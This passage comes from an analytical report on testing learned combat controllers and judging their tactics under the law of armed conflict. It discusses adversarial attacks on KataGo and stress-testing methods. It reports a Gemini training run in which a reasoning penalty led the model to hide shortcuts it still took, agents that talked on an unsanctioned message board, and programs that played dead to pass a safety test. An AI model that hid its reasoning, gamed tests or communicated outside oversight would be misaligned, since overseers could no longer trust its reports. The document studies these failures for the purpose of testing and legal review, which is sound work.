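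Developers also have to decide whether a rule applies to one side or both. If only the controller is penalised for coming within 500 feet of an opponent, its opponents can learn to fly straight at it, because the controller will turn away first and expose its tail. If both sides are penalised, head-on attacks may disappear from training, and the controller may never learn to survive one. It is probably best to apply the rule to the controller and exempt at least some of its opponents. A one-sided rule makes even a fight between identical aircraft asymmetric, and Pierron and Lahire list robustness in asymmetric fights among the field's unsolved problems.

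Opponents can also exploit rules that protect civilians. If the controller may not fire near an airliner, its opponents can learn to fly beside airliners. This is useful practice, since real enemies may do the same, but it will lower the controller's win rate, and developers may be tempted to relax the rule to raise it again.

### Penalties that change what is visible

A penalty applies to the breaches that a detector finds. Training can reduce the penalty by making the controller break the rule less often or by moving the breaches to places where the detector misses them, and the developers' figures improve in both cases.

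Google reported a related effect in a language model in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone relying on the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

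This was one small run, separate from any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the small run.

A dogfighting controller doesn't write out its reasoning, so the result doesn't transfer directly. The nearest equivalents to written reasoning are the records a reviewer relies on, such as the list of civilians the aircraft has detected. If developers penalise the controller for firing when that list isn't empty, it may learn to keep the list empty by not searching for civilians. Developers should therefore keep some detectors out of training and give them only to the reviewers.

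### What a reviewer can learn from training

The training record is most useful for showing what the controller was not taught. If the simulator contained no civilians, and no reward, mask or human example concerned them, a reviewer can conclude without watching any fights that nothing taught the controller to spare them. A penalty for breaches shows only that training discouraged them to some degree, in the situations that the simulator produced and the detector recognised. The reviewer can check how large the penalty was compared with the gain from a breach, and how many breaches remained at the end of training, but the answers won't establish that the controller will obey the rule in new situations.

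They also apply only to the network that run produced. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, the ten drone controllers trained with a multiplier shared the same reward, rule and method, and differed only in their random starts. Their typical share of safe runs was 64.3%, with a confidence interval from 19% to 100%. If a developer repeats an approved training recipe, the new controller may therefore keep the rule much less reliably than the one the reviewer approved.

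## Searching for unexpected tactics before deployment

Reviewers have to judge a controller by its behaviour, but ordinary test fights mostly show how it usually behaves. If a controller fires on an airliner only when the airliner descends through a dogfight with its transponder off, a million random simulations may never produce that situation. Testers therefore have to use software to search for situations in which the controller breaks a rule or does something nobody has seen before.

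### Opponents rewarded for causing a violation

AlphaStar's exploiter agents learned to beat its main agents. Testers can train an opponent in a similar way, but reward it for making the controller break a rule, whether or not the opponent survives.

Testers first freeze the controller so that it can't learn from the test. They then write the rule as a margin that is negative when the rule is broken, and set limits on what the opponent may do. The opponent learns by trial and error. At the end of each fight, its reward is the margin with the sign reversed, so a pass 80 feet inside the 500-foot limit gives it +80. If the opponent broke its own limits, it gets a large penalty instead. The testers save every fight that contains a violation.

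The limits are essential because an opponent without them will ram the controller's vehicle. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) used a reward of this kind to test driving software. In one test, a car merged from the next lane and tried to make the tested car hit it. The merging car had to be in front when it changed lanes, since otherwise it could always cause a crash by swerving sideways. With that limit, it caused a collision in 71% of episodes after two and a half hours of training, and in 76% after nine and a half.

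The opponent can also be a civilian. To test whether a controller identifies its targets, testers could train a simulated airliner by rewarding it whenever the controller shoots at it. The airliner would have to keep to civilian speeds and altitudes and answer its radio, so any shot it provoked would be hard to blame on its behavior.

Testers can reuse a trained opponent after the controller changes because, unlike a fixed list of moves, it reacts to what the controller does. But the opponent performs worse as conditions move away from those it was trained in. Qin and colleagues trained a pursuer to catch a fleeing target on a four-by-four grid, where it succeeded from 68% of starting positions, against about 10% for pursuers that moved at random. On a ten-by-ten grid, it succeeded from only 9%, though the random pursuer succeeded from 0.3%. An old opponent is therefore useful for a quick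 check of a retrained controller, but if it finds nothing, testers still need to train a new opponent.

Rules that begin with "if" need extra care, because a controller can satisfy them without doing anything when the condition never arises. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) searches for encounters in which a learned ship controller breaks the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. For example, if two ships are on crossing courses, one of them must give way, but this rule isn't tested when the ships never come near each other. The search therefore first steers the other ship into an encounter where the rule applies, then tries to make the controller break it. The other ship must obey its own rules throughout, so that any violation is the controller's fault. Testers of the firing rule should likewise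 record a fight in which the aircraft never fires as untested, not as passed.

Müller and colleagues feed the violations back into training, which made the ships follow the rules more consistently. This is a good use of the violations, but a controller trained against one search method will look more compliant under that method than it is. Developers should keep at least one search method out of training and reserve it for the reviewers.

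### What an odd opponent did to KataGo

The best evidence that such searches are necessary comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs were rewarded for winning rather than for provoking a violation, but the method was otherwise the same.

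The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary in games against it, using only the adversary's moves as training data. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, and it used the answers to plan ahead. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

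The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

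The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without look-ahead. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

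The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. In self-play, KataGo had only met opponents that played as it did, so its training did little to teach it how to answer this strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had used the weakness before.

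KataGo's developer began to defend against the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The figures in brackets are the number of positions the defending program searched per move.

| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against newly trained attacks |
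|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 65% of games to a new ring attack (4,096) and 91% to a different trick (512) |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 42% to the last adversary (65,536) and 81% to one trained separately (512) |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary (512) | Lost 78% to an adapted one (65,536) |

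The defences made attacks harder. For instance, the adversary that won 81% of games against the second defence won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. But every defence failed against at least one new adversary. To a human player, the new ring attacks differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to stop. The defended programs had learned to recognise particular rings and did not generalise to others.

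The experiments show that a Go program can be superhuman on average and still lose almost every game to a weak but unusual opponent. The percentages don't apply to air combat, which lacks Go's fixed rules and full information. But a controller that wins 99% of its fights against its own league could have a similar weakness, and that weakness might affect whom it shoots. The results also show why testers who repair a fault need to train a new opponent against the repaired controller, because replaying the old attack will almost certainly make the repair look successful.

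### Adaptive stress testing

A trained opponent finds failures without regard to how likely they are. If a controller fails only when a gust, a sensor fault and a lost radio link coincide within the same second, the reviewer will want to know about it, but will worry more about a failure that needs only the gust. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the aim as

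maximise Π p(x_t | s_t), subject to the last state being a failure

where x_t is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust or a turn by another pilot, and p(x_t | s_t) is its probability in the current situation s_t.

To run such a search, testers need a simulator with a probability attached to every disturbance, a definition of failure, and a measure of how close a run came to it. A learning program then chooses the disturbances. At each step, its score changes by log p(x_t | s_t), where x_t is the disturbance and s_t is the current state. This is a penalty that grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. The program gets a large bonus if the run ends in failure and otherwise loses points in proportion to how far the run was from failure, so its score improves as it gets closer. A failure that needs three independent events with a probability of 0.1 each loses 6.9 points, while one that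 needs a single event with a probability of 0.0001 loses 9.2, so the first scores higher.

Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They had the system only as finished software that hid its internal state, so the search controlled the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

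The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then picked the pilots' manoeuvres to make it worse, so these figures do not measure the risk of collision in ordinary flight. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the first pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent that pilot towards the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised, which real pilots rarely do.

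The ranking is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. Lee and colleagues took theirs from a large body of American radar data, but still judged that some sudden manoeuvres were rarer than the model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that real pilots get. Nobody has comparable data on enemy pilots in a future war, and those pilots would deliberately choose moves that cause trouble. Adaptive stress testing therefore suits weather, sensor errors, lost links and civilian traffic, while a trained opponent better represents the enemy.

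A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where one fails and the other does not. Across 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near-collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. With the roles reversed, they found 39. An air force could use this variant to compare a retrained network with the version its lawyers approved, and find situations where the new network breaks a rule that the old one followed, even if the new one is better overall.

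Engineers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). According to the same review, stress tests may not cover every scenario, so they provide no guarantees about performance.

### Filling a grid of behaviour types

Both methods described so far tend to return the same few failures many times, because they keep whatever scores best. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example of each type. The standard version is MAP-Elites.

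1. Choose two or more measurable features and divide their ranges into a grid of cells.
2. Run some random situations and put each into the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a stored situation, change it slightly and run it.
4. Store the result if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the situation already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the grid stops changing.

The search keeps a strange situation with a low score unless it finds a better one in the same cell. Small changes to that situation can lead to others that a random search would rarely reach.

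The features depend on the subject. *DEI* (2026) uses the method to breed small programs that fight each other inside a computer's memory. It sorts them by the share of memory they touch and by their length multiplied by their survival time. *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021) uses the same method to produce programs that play games in different styles.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used it to test a finished program, TiZero. TiZero learned simulated eleven-a-side football partly through self-play over 45 days and beat earlier programs by a large margin. They divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and varied where the ball and players started. They scored each start by how much better another program did from it than TiZero did. The comparison programs were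 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted ones, all nominally weaker.

From random starts, TiZero did slightly better than the weaker programs. But in about 90% of the situations that the search stored, a weaker program did better than TiZero. The researchers watched the worst cases and found that TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal for no visible reason. Three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them with the ball. The offside passes are the most relevant to military use, because TiZero was breaking a basic rule of a game it had supposedly mastered, and its results did not reveal this.

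Testers of a dogfighting controller might sort its fights into a grid by the range at which it opens fire and how long it watches the target first, and score each fight by how badly the controller breaks a rule. Even one fight in which it fires at long range after watching the target for less than a second would fill the corresponding cell.

The main weakness is that people choose the features. If nobody includes the time since the enemy pilot ejected, a habit of firing at parachutes can end up in the same cell as ordinary second attacks. Adding features quickly makes the grid too large, since five features with ten divisions each give 100,000 cells. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) makes a similar criticism of cells fixed in advance and has software learn the divisions from observed behaviour. This helps with types of behaviour nobody foresaw, but the learned divisions are unlabelled, so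 somebody still has to watch the recordings to find out what they mean.

### Grouping and naming the recordings

After these searches, testers may have a hundred thousand recorded fights. They can make sense of the recordings by grouping similar ones and asking people to name the groups.

The testers first cut each recording into clips around important events, such as a merge or a first shot, so that they can compare similar moments. They describe each clip with a list of numbers, such as the distance, angle and speed at each tenth of a second, and a clustering program groups clips with similar numbers. Pilots and lawyers then watch several clips from the middle of each group and several from its edges. They name the group, for example "head-on gun pass", or mark it as unexplained. If they disagree about the name, the group may contain two tactics and the testers should split it. For example,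 a pilot might call a group "second attack on a damaged aircraft", while a lawyer notices that in a third of the clips the crew had already ejected.

Lee and colleagues sorted their near-collisions by hand, which is reasonable for 18 or 25. With thousands, people need software for the first sorting. Many clustering programs label recordings that fit no group as noise and discard them, so reviewers should ask for those recordings first.

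The number of rare groups gives a rough idea of what the testers have not seen. A formula named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next fight shows a new type of behaviour as

n₁ / N

where N is the number of fights and n₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If 10,000 random fights contain six such types, the estimate is 0.06%, or about three fights in the next 5,000. It applies only to fights drawn at random from the same conditions, so testers have to keep the random fights separate from those that a search produced. (How far such samples can limit a violation rate is a separate statistical question.) The testers should also report how many recordings remain unnamed. A report that names 97% of the recordings sounds thorough, but the other 3% of 100,000 is 3,000 fights that nobody understands.

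### The tester's choices, and signs of a narrow search

The first choice is how detailed the simulator should be. A simple one can run far more fights, but the search will exploit its faults, much as OpenAI's hide-and-seek players exploited faults in theirs. A detailed one is slower and still has faults. A sensible compromise is to search in the simple simulator, then use the detailed one to rerun whatever turns up. Testers should keep the cases that don't recur in the detailed simulator and note why, since the only reason may be that it models something else badly.

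Testers must also decide how much computing to use. Finding the passing trick against KataGo took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the strongest version of the original ring attack took 14%. Testers limited to 1% might have found only the passing trick and reported that the program had no serious weakness once that was fixed. It helps to state the limit as a share of the computing used to train the controller, because an enemy who captures an aircraft and copies its software faces no such limit.

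Testers must also decide who plays the adversary. Scripted opponents are easy to run and repeatable, but they can't adjust to what the controller does. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test military plans in a simulator and warn that a test against fixed scripts can turn into one-sided target practice. They built an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go and moves its defences accordingly. On average, it suppressed the attacking force 31.8% more than a rule-based opponent did. Learned opponents have blind spots too, so it is worth having experienced pilots also try to provoke unexpected tactics from the controller. As the KataGo case shows, a person can learn an attack that a machine found, and may then think of variations.

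A search was probably too narrow if every failure it found belongs to the same group. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. Different starting points are therefore worth trying, although the same one led back to a ring attack against another defence. Other bad signs are that the search was still finding new groups when the budget ran out, that large parts of the grid are empty for no physical reason, and that most of the fights never triggered the rule.

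Testers can also check the search by planting a fault. They train a copy of the controller to do something forbidden in rare circumstances, such as firing on a descending parachute below 2,000 feet, and give it to a search team that doesn't know what to look for. If the team misses the planted fault, its failure to find faults in the real controller is weak evidence that there are none.

### Groups of aircraft

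Tests of a single aircraft can miss tactics that need several aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. With three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found encounters in which each received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they stayed at similar heights while closing on each other. No test with two aircraft could have produced this failure. The developers already knew of it, which suggests the search was finding real problems.

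A group can also defeat the purpose of a rule that each member obeys. If an order limits each aircraft to six engagements an hour, eight aircraft can still make 48, all against the same convoy. If a rule requires an aircraft to identify a target before firing, one aircraft may learn to pass on a doubtful identification that a second treats as certain. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and warns that outputs valid for each component may conflict when the components work together. It adds that behaviour which emerges only when components are combined is hard to trace to any one of them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a July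 cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

To test a group of aircraft, testers need rules for the group's total behaviour as well as for each member, and features that describe the group, such as how many aircraft attack the same target. The search should vary the size of the group, destroy some members during the fight, cut or delay the radio links, and mix old and new versions of the software, since a fleet is rarely updated all at once. When a joint tactic appears, testers can rerun the fight with different aircraft replaced by scripted ones, first singly and then in pairs. If replacing one aircraft makes the tactic disappear, that aircraft is part of it. If the tactic disappears only when two are replaced together, either one can fill the same role.

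### The record for legal reviewers

The search should produce a short record of each tactic for lawyers to review, since they can't do much with a hundred thousand recordings or a list of formulas. Even tactics that look harmless should have a record, because the testers may not know which details matter legally. An invented example shows what a record might contain.

| Part of the record | Example |
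|---|---|
| Tactic | Turns back towards an aircraft it has already hit and fires again |
| Trigger | The target is descending within 3,000 feet and no other enemy is within five miles |
| Frequency | 31 of 20,000 random fights over open sea; 640 of 5,000 fights chosen by a search |
| Examples | 12 fights in which it happened, and 12 similar ones in which it did not |

Testers should describe what the aircraft does and leave out why, since words like "finishes off" suggest a judgement. To find the trigger, they change one condition at a time until the tactic stops. In the example, they would move the second enemy closer in steps and note the distance at which the controller turns towards it instead. The trigger they identify is still a guess about a neural network, so they should record how many new fights it predicted correctly and how many it did not.

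The record needs to report separately how often the tactic occurs in random fights under the stated conditions and how often it occurs in the search, where somebody is trying to provoke it, as an enemy might. A single combined percentage would describe neither. The record should also include an account of the search, covering the simulator, the budget, the adversaries, the rules tested, and the recordings that nobody could name.

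Testers need to be able to replay the examples. Lee and colleagues' search returns the list of seeds that led to each failure, so anyone with the same simulator can reproduce it exactly. Testers should store the seeds with the network version, the simulator version and the processor type, because the processor type changed the results for Lockheed Martin's program. The replay should show the aircraft's sensor readings alongside what was really there. If a lawyer asks whether the aircraft would still have fired had it detected the parachute two seconds earlier, the testers can change that one detail and run the fight again.

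## Deciding whether a discovered tactic is lawful

Once a lawyer knows what a controller does and how often, they need to work out which rules the tactic could break, and when. They can use Article 36's phrase "in some or all circumstances" to frame this question for a single tactic, even in a state that has no duty to review tactics separately.

### A sequence of questions

The reviewer should first decide whether the tactic is always unlawful. A fake surrender is unlawful at any time or place because it succeeds only if the enemy respects the law. Many other tactics are unlawful only in some circumstances. For those, the reviewer lists the facts that determine whether the tactic is lawful, such as whether a tank's crew has climbed out, and asks whether the system can sense them in time. If the law never prohibits the tactic, orders or training rules may still prohibit it.

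The last question is whether restricting the tactic would make it lawful. A restriction works only if it removes the unlawful cases and depends on facts that the system can sense or a person can supply beforehand.

These questions are hard to answer in the abstract. In June 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a set of fictional military scenarios for this kind of analysis. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* counts 43 of them, on land, at sea and in the air. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) sets some in a war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and others in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Each scenario has a mission, a target and several ways an autonomous weapon might be used. It also has variables, such as the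 presence of civilians or a failing radio link, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain variant.

The compendium contains legal questions but no answers, and it leaves out specific weapons and rules of engagement so that each state can add its own. A reviewer can place a discovered tactic in one of its scenarios, change one variable at a time and note where the legal answer changes. Persi Paoli and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a lawful use to the technical requirements, from which engineers could learn what the system must be able to sense.

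The five tactics that follow are all hypothetical.

### Two hypothetical tactics that the law allows

Suppose an uncrewed fighter has learned the head-on gun pass used in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The pass breaks training rules but is not in itself unlawful, so the air force can forbid it in exercises and allow it in combat. The reviewer still has to ask how the aircraft identifies its target as hostile, but the same question would arise if it fired a missile from 20 miles away.

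In the second hypothetical, one aircraft in a group slows down and flies unsteadily, as if damaged, and two others shoot down whoever comes to finish it off. This is a ruse, which Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I permits. A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict or making the enemy rely on a protection under that law. The ICRC lists camouflage, decoys, feints and false information as examples. A damaged warplane has no special protection, so the enemy pilot is wrong about the danger but not about any legal duty. According to an ICRC commentary quoted in *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, a deception is perfidy only if the enemy's confidence rests on "a situation which requires protection" under the law.

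Small changes can turn this ruse into a violation. Suppose an uncrewed warship learned the same trick but sent a distress signal before opening fire, which would invite a rescue. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, treat an attack under feigned distress at sea as perfidious. They also note that custom lets a warship fly a false flag until it opens fire but doesn't give military aircraft the same right. A disguise that a policy learned in a naval simulator may therefore be unlawful once developers transfer the policy to an aircraft.

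Some disguises are harder to classify. Henderson and colleagues consider an underwater vehicle shaped like a fish, which the enemy ignores because it seems harmless. They think this is closer to camouflage than to perfidy, provided nobody has deliberately tried to pass it off as something the law protects.

### A hypothetical fake surrender

The third hypothetical is an uncrewed ground vehicle that stops when it is outnumbered, points its gun at the ground and raises a white panel. When enemy soldiers hold their fire and approach, the vehicle shoots them at close range.

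Self-play could plausibly produce this tactic. Raising the panel gives a large advantage if the simulated opponents' developers have taught them to respect surrender, but none if the opponents shoot at everything. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a loosely similar case in evolutionary search, where programs learned to "play dead" to get past a safety test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants.

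Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by resort to perfidy. Henderson and colleagues divide perfidy into three elements: an identifiable act, the enemy's resulting belief that the law protects them or requires them to protect the other side, and an intention to betray that belief. The article's examples include feigning surrender, incapacitation by wounds, and civilian status. According to the CCDCOE, the American law-of-war manual suggests a narrower rule, under which such deception may be lawful when it serves only to capture people.

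The vehicle's act satisfies the first two elements, and people die as a result. If the act destroyed only an uncrewed enemy vehicle, Article 37 would not apply, because it doesn't cover damage to property. Two fleets of uncrewed machines could therefore deceive each other this way without committing perfidy, but a force that got used to the tactic would probably use it against people eventually.

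A false emblem is easier to judge. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Kwik and Wiese imagine software that defends a military computer network and is rewarded for reducing successful attacks. If it finds that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone, it might build a decoy that looks like one. Article 38 bans misuse of the emblem outright, so Kwik and Wiese conclude that it doesn't matter whether the operators foresaw the decoy or whether it deceived anyone. Posing as a civilian network seems to be permissible if the purpose is purely defensive.

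The enemy may also be a machine. Perfidy depends on "confidence" and belief, and Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, argued that software has neither, so fooling an autonomous weapon might not count. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which Velenczei co-wrote with Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik, favours a broader reading. In its main example, a convoy of uncrewed vehicles transmits medical codes, the defenders' software withholds fire, and the convoy then launches armed drones that kill people. The three lawyers argue that the software relied on the codes in the sense that matters, because the codes caused it to hold its fire. In their view the rule exists to keep protective signals reliable, and they cite paragraph 1500 of the Red Cross's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues,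 1987).

The broader reading is more convincing because the narrow one would give a force a reason to stop teaching its machines to respect medical signals. Machines taught to respect them would make the force easier to attack, and the law would not protect it against the trick.

### Whether an optimiser can intend to betray

The third element, intent, is the hardest to apply to the fake surrender, because the system was trained to raise a score and nobody asked for treachery. White and colleagues attribute intent to the people who design, deploy or direct a system, and they limit their conclusion to deliberate deception. They leave open what should happen when a perfidious result emerges without clear human intent, including whether recklessness would be enough.

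Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks law based on individual intent does not work for such cases. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator was sent to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Ukraine. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Its operators had chosen a category of target but no particular victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes the opposing view, that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does. But Article 37 requires an intention to betray, which is different from responsibility for a weapon.

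If nobody could have expected the vehicle's first fake surrender, it is probably not perfidy. The position changes once the operators know about the tactic. Suppose testers report it in 40 of 10,000 fights and the commander deploys the vehicle anyway. About two fake surrenders should then be expected over 500 engagements. If the commander kept the vehicle because the trick wins fights, the intent is plain. If the commander disliked the trick but valued the vehicle for other reasons, the intent is less clear. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, people also intend a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Two expected cases in 500 engagements may or may not meet that test, and a court might read "intent to betray" as requiring an actual purpose. Henderson and colleagues observe that the law is unclear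 on whether to judge this intent objectively or subjectively.

An armed force that never searches for such tactics can claim that each one was a surprise, which gives it a reason not to search. White and colleagues expect states to defend deceptions as an "unforeseen byproduct" of learning, and they think that testing this defence will require access to the system and its design history.

A reviewer should classify a fake surrender as prohibited in all circumstances, and doesn't need to wait for the courts before doing so. Once the tactic comes up for review, the force knows about it, so approving the controller would mean choosing to keep the tactic.

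The reviewer first needs to establish that a vehicle that stops and lowers its gun is faking surrender, since it may also stop to steady its aim. Testers can train a fresh copy of the system against opponents that ignore surrender. If the copy never learns to stop and lower its gun, the original tactic probably exploited the enemy's respect for the law, though this doesn't prove intent.

Removing the white panel from the vehicle's available actions would not be enough. The controller could still stop and lower its gun, which enemy soldiers may also take for surrender, and developers cannot forbid the vehicle to stop. They will probably have to retrain the controller.

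### A hypothetical second attack on a damaged vehicle

In the fourth hypothetical, an armed drone disables an armoured vehicle, circles back and fires at it again. Optimisers will tend to find this tactic if the score counts hits or confirmed kills, because a target that can't move or shoot is easy to hit. The people inside are also the most likely to be hors de combat.

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is recognised as out of the fight, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. It covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A crew does not become protected just because its vehicle has stopped, so the second attack is lawful in some cases and unlawful in others. The table sorts invented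 examples of these cases by UNIDIR's three kinds of variant.

| Variant | What the drone detects | Position under Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Closed hatches, and a turret turning to follow the drone | The crew is still fighting, so the drone may attack again |
| Adverse | Two unarmed people lying motionless beside the vehicle | They appear to be incapacitated, so the drone may not attack them |
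| Uncertain | Smoke over the vehicle, and no shots for 40 seconds | The answer depends on what the drone could reasonably have found out |

The words "should be recognized" matter most when a person's status is uncertain. If a drone had an infrared camera and there was no reason to hurry, the force can't defend an attack by saying that the drone failed to detect the wounded. The article has no express rule for doubt, unlike Article 50, under which a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The vehicle may remain a lawful target after its crew has left if the enemy could repair it. In that case, lawyers disagree over whether expected harm to wounded soldiers nearby counts in the proportionality test, because the treaty's wording of the test mentions only civilians.

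A wound alone does not protect a soldier under Article 41. In Ukraine, wounded soldiers have reportedly served as decoys whose approach draws fire and reveals Ukrainian positions, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*. A soldier who limps forward on such a mission may still be able to fight, in which case Article 41 does not apply. A classifier that treated every limp as incapacity would therefore protect more people than the law requires. That error is much better than the opposite one, in which a controller learns to prefer slow targets.

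Restrictions can address much of this problem. The force could forbid a second attack unless the vehicle has moved or fired since the first, which a drone can usually detect, though some repairable vehicles would then survive. It could also require a human operator to approve every second attack, but it would then have to give up the tactic whenever the radio link fails. The ICRC would go further for people outside vehicles. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, it recommends a treaty ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack humans directly, but states have not agreed to one.

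### A hypothetical escape over a town

In the fifth hypothetical, when an enemy fighter chases an uncrewed aircraft, the aircraft turns towards the nearest town and flies low over the roofs. In the simulator, enemies often hold their fire over the town, but when they do shoot, their missiles sometimes land in the streets.

Article 51(7) forbids a party to use the presence of civilians to make a place immune from military operations, particularly "in attempts to shield military objectives from attacks". An attempt implies a purpose, so this rule also raises the problem of intent. Testers can again look for what the tactic exploits, here by moving the simulated town. If the aircraft follows the town to its new position, it is using the civilians. If it keeps flying down the same valley, it may be hiding from radar, and the town was there by coincidence.

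Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not just attacks, and this duty doesn't depend on purpose. If the aircraft could have escaped over open sea just as easily, the route over the town is very hard to justify, regardless of why the controller learned it. The enemy must still protect the civilians too, even if the other side is using them as shields.

A related tactic would redirect the enemy's fire by deceiving its software. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, cites a model turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed in 2017, which Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty. Kwik imagines a force that causes an enemy's autonomous weapon to misidentify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it shoots at shoppers instead of soldiers. Deceiving a sensor is normally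 a lawful ruse. Kwik proposes that foreseeable harm should determine when the deception becomes an attack, and when the main duty of precaution passes from the weapon's owner to whoever deceived it. This is one scholar's proposal and not settled law, but it suits learned tactics well, because a test that shows where the missiles land makes the harm foreseeable.

The force can use a map to restrict the escape route, keeping the aircraft a set distance from towns except when it is attacking an approved target. But a map does not show a column of refugees on a road, so the aircraft would also have to detect people or stay away from roads.

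### How reliable the machine has to be

Some breaches are mistakes, such as when a classifier misidentifies an ambulance as a troop carrier. The law tolerates reasonable mistakes by people, but lawyers disagree about how many to tolerate from machines. That dispute does not extend to the fake surrender, which is not a mistake and remains a breach even if the controller feigns surrender less often than human soldiers do.

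One approach is to keep a standard meant for human attackers, such as the Yugoslavia tribunal's "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful. Software has no beliefs, so the standard has to apply to the commander. The reviewer would ask whether a reasonable commander who had read the test results would rely on the system for a given mission.

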